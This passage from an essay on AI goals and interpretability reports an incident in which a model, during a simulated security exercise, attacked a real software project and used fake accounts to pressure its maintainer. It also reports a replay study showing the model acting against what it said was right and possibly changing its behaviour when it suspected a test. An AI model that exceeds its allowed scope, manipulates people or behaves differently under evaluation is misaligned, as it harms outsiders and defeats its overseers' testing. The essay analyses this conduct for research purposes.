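Researchers can also learn what a system's behaviour serves by rerunning a situation with changes. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network with internet access switched on. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

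During the attack, the model had described its targets as part of the simulation. It may have made an honest mistake, in which case better information should stop it, or it may have been set on finishing the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the run from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

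With about four additions, the model usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm.

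So the model could draw the right conclusion, but this did not control what it did during the task. Honest error is therefore a poor explanation for much of the behaviour. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked the model whether the maintainer was real, it also gave bad arguments that he was simulated, and they never saw it make a clearly bad argument that he was real. They think it was probably reasoning towards whatever would let it complete the task, but they call this difficult to analyse and note that their evidence about the role of training is indirect. They relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, and did not decode its activations.

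Replay results are harder to interpret when a model may suspect that it is being tested, a problem that did not arise in CoinRun. In a further 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in at most 1 per cent. The later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real and how much is a response to the suspected test.

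### Does it matter whether the goal is inside?

Hubinger and colleagues give one reason to think it matters whether a system represents its objective. A system that computes its actions from an internal objective can find new ways to achieve it in situations that nobody trained it for, whereas a system that relies on habits may fail. The replayed incident suggests another reason, because if a system behaves differently when it suspects a test, more behavioural tests may not reveal what it would do otherwise, but a reliable way to read its objective would.

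On the other side, harm comes from what a system does. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin in level after level, and people could predict that it would do so again without finding an objective inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research in which the brains of mice tracked their progress through a task, so the mice may not have needed to represent the goal to reach it. This is one reason Rajcic and Søgaard prefer simulations to probes.

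I find the strong version of the first view hard to defend, because in CoinRun a target carried over to new levels without any sign of an internal objective. Internal evidence can even mislead. The critic in CoinRun assigned value to the wall that the actor ran through, and Leela can represent a good line of play but choose another move. Still, watching behaviour is enough only if the tests resemble the situations that matter, and that gets harder to arrange as models get better at recognising tests.

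In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues altered the network's representations of routes but not of targets. A more direct experiment would leave the board unchanged and alter only the network's representation of where a target is. If the agent then pushed a box to the new place, found its own route there and changed that route when something blocked it, the representation would be something like the thermostat's dial.
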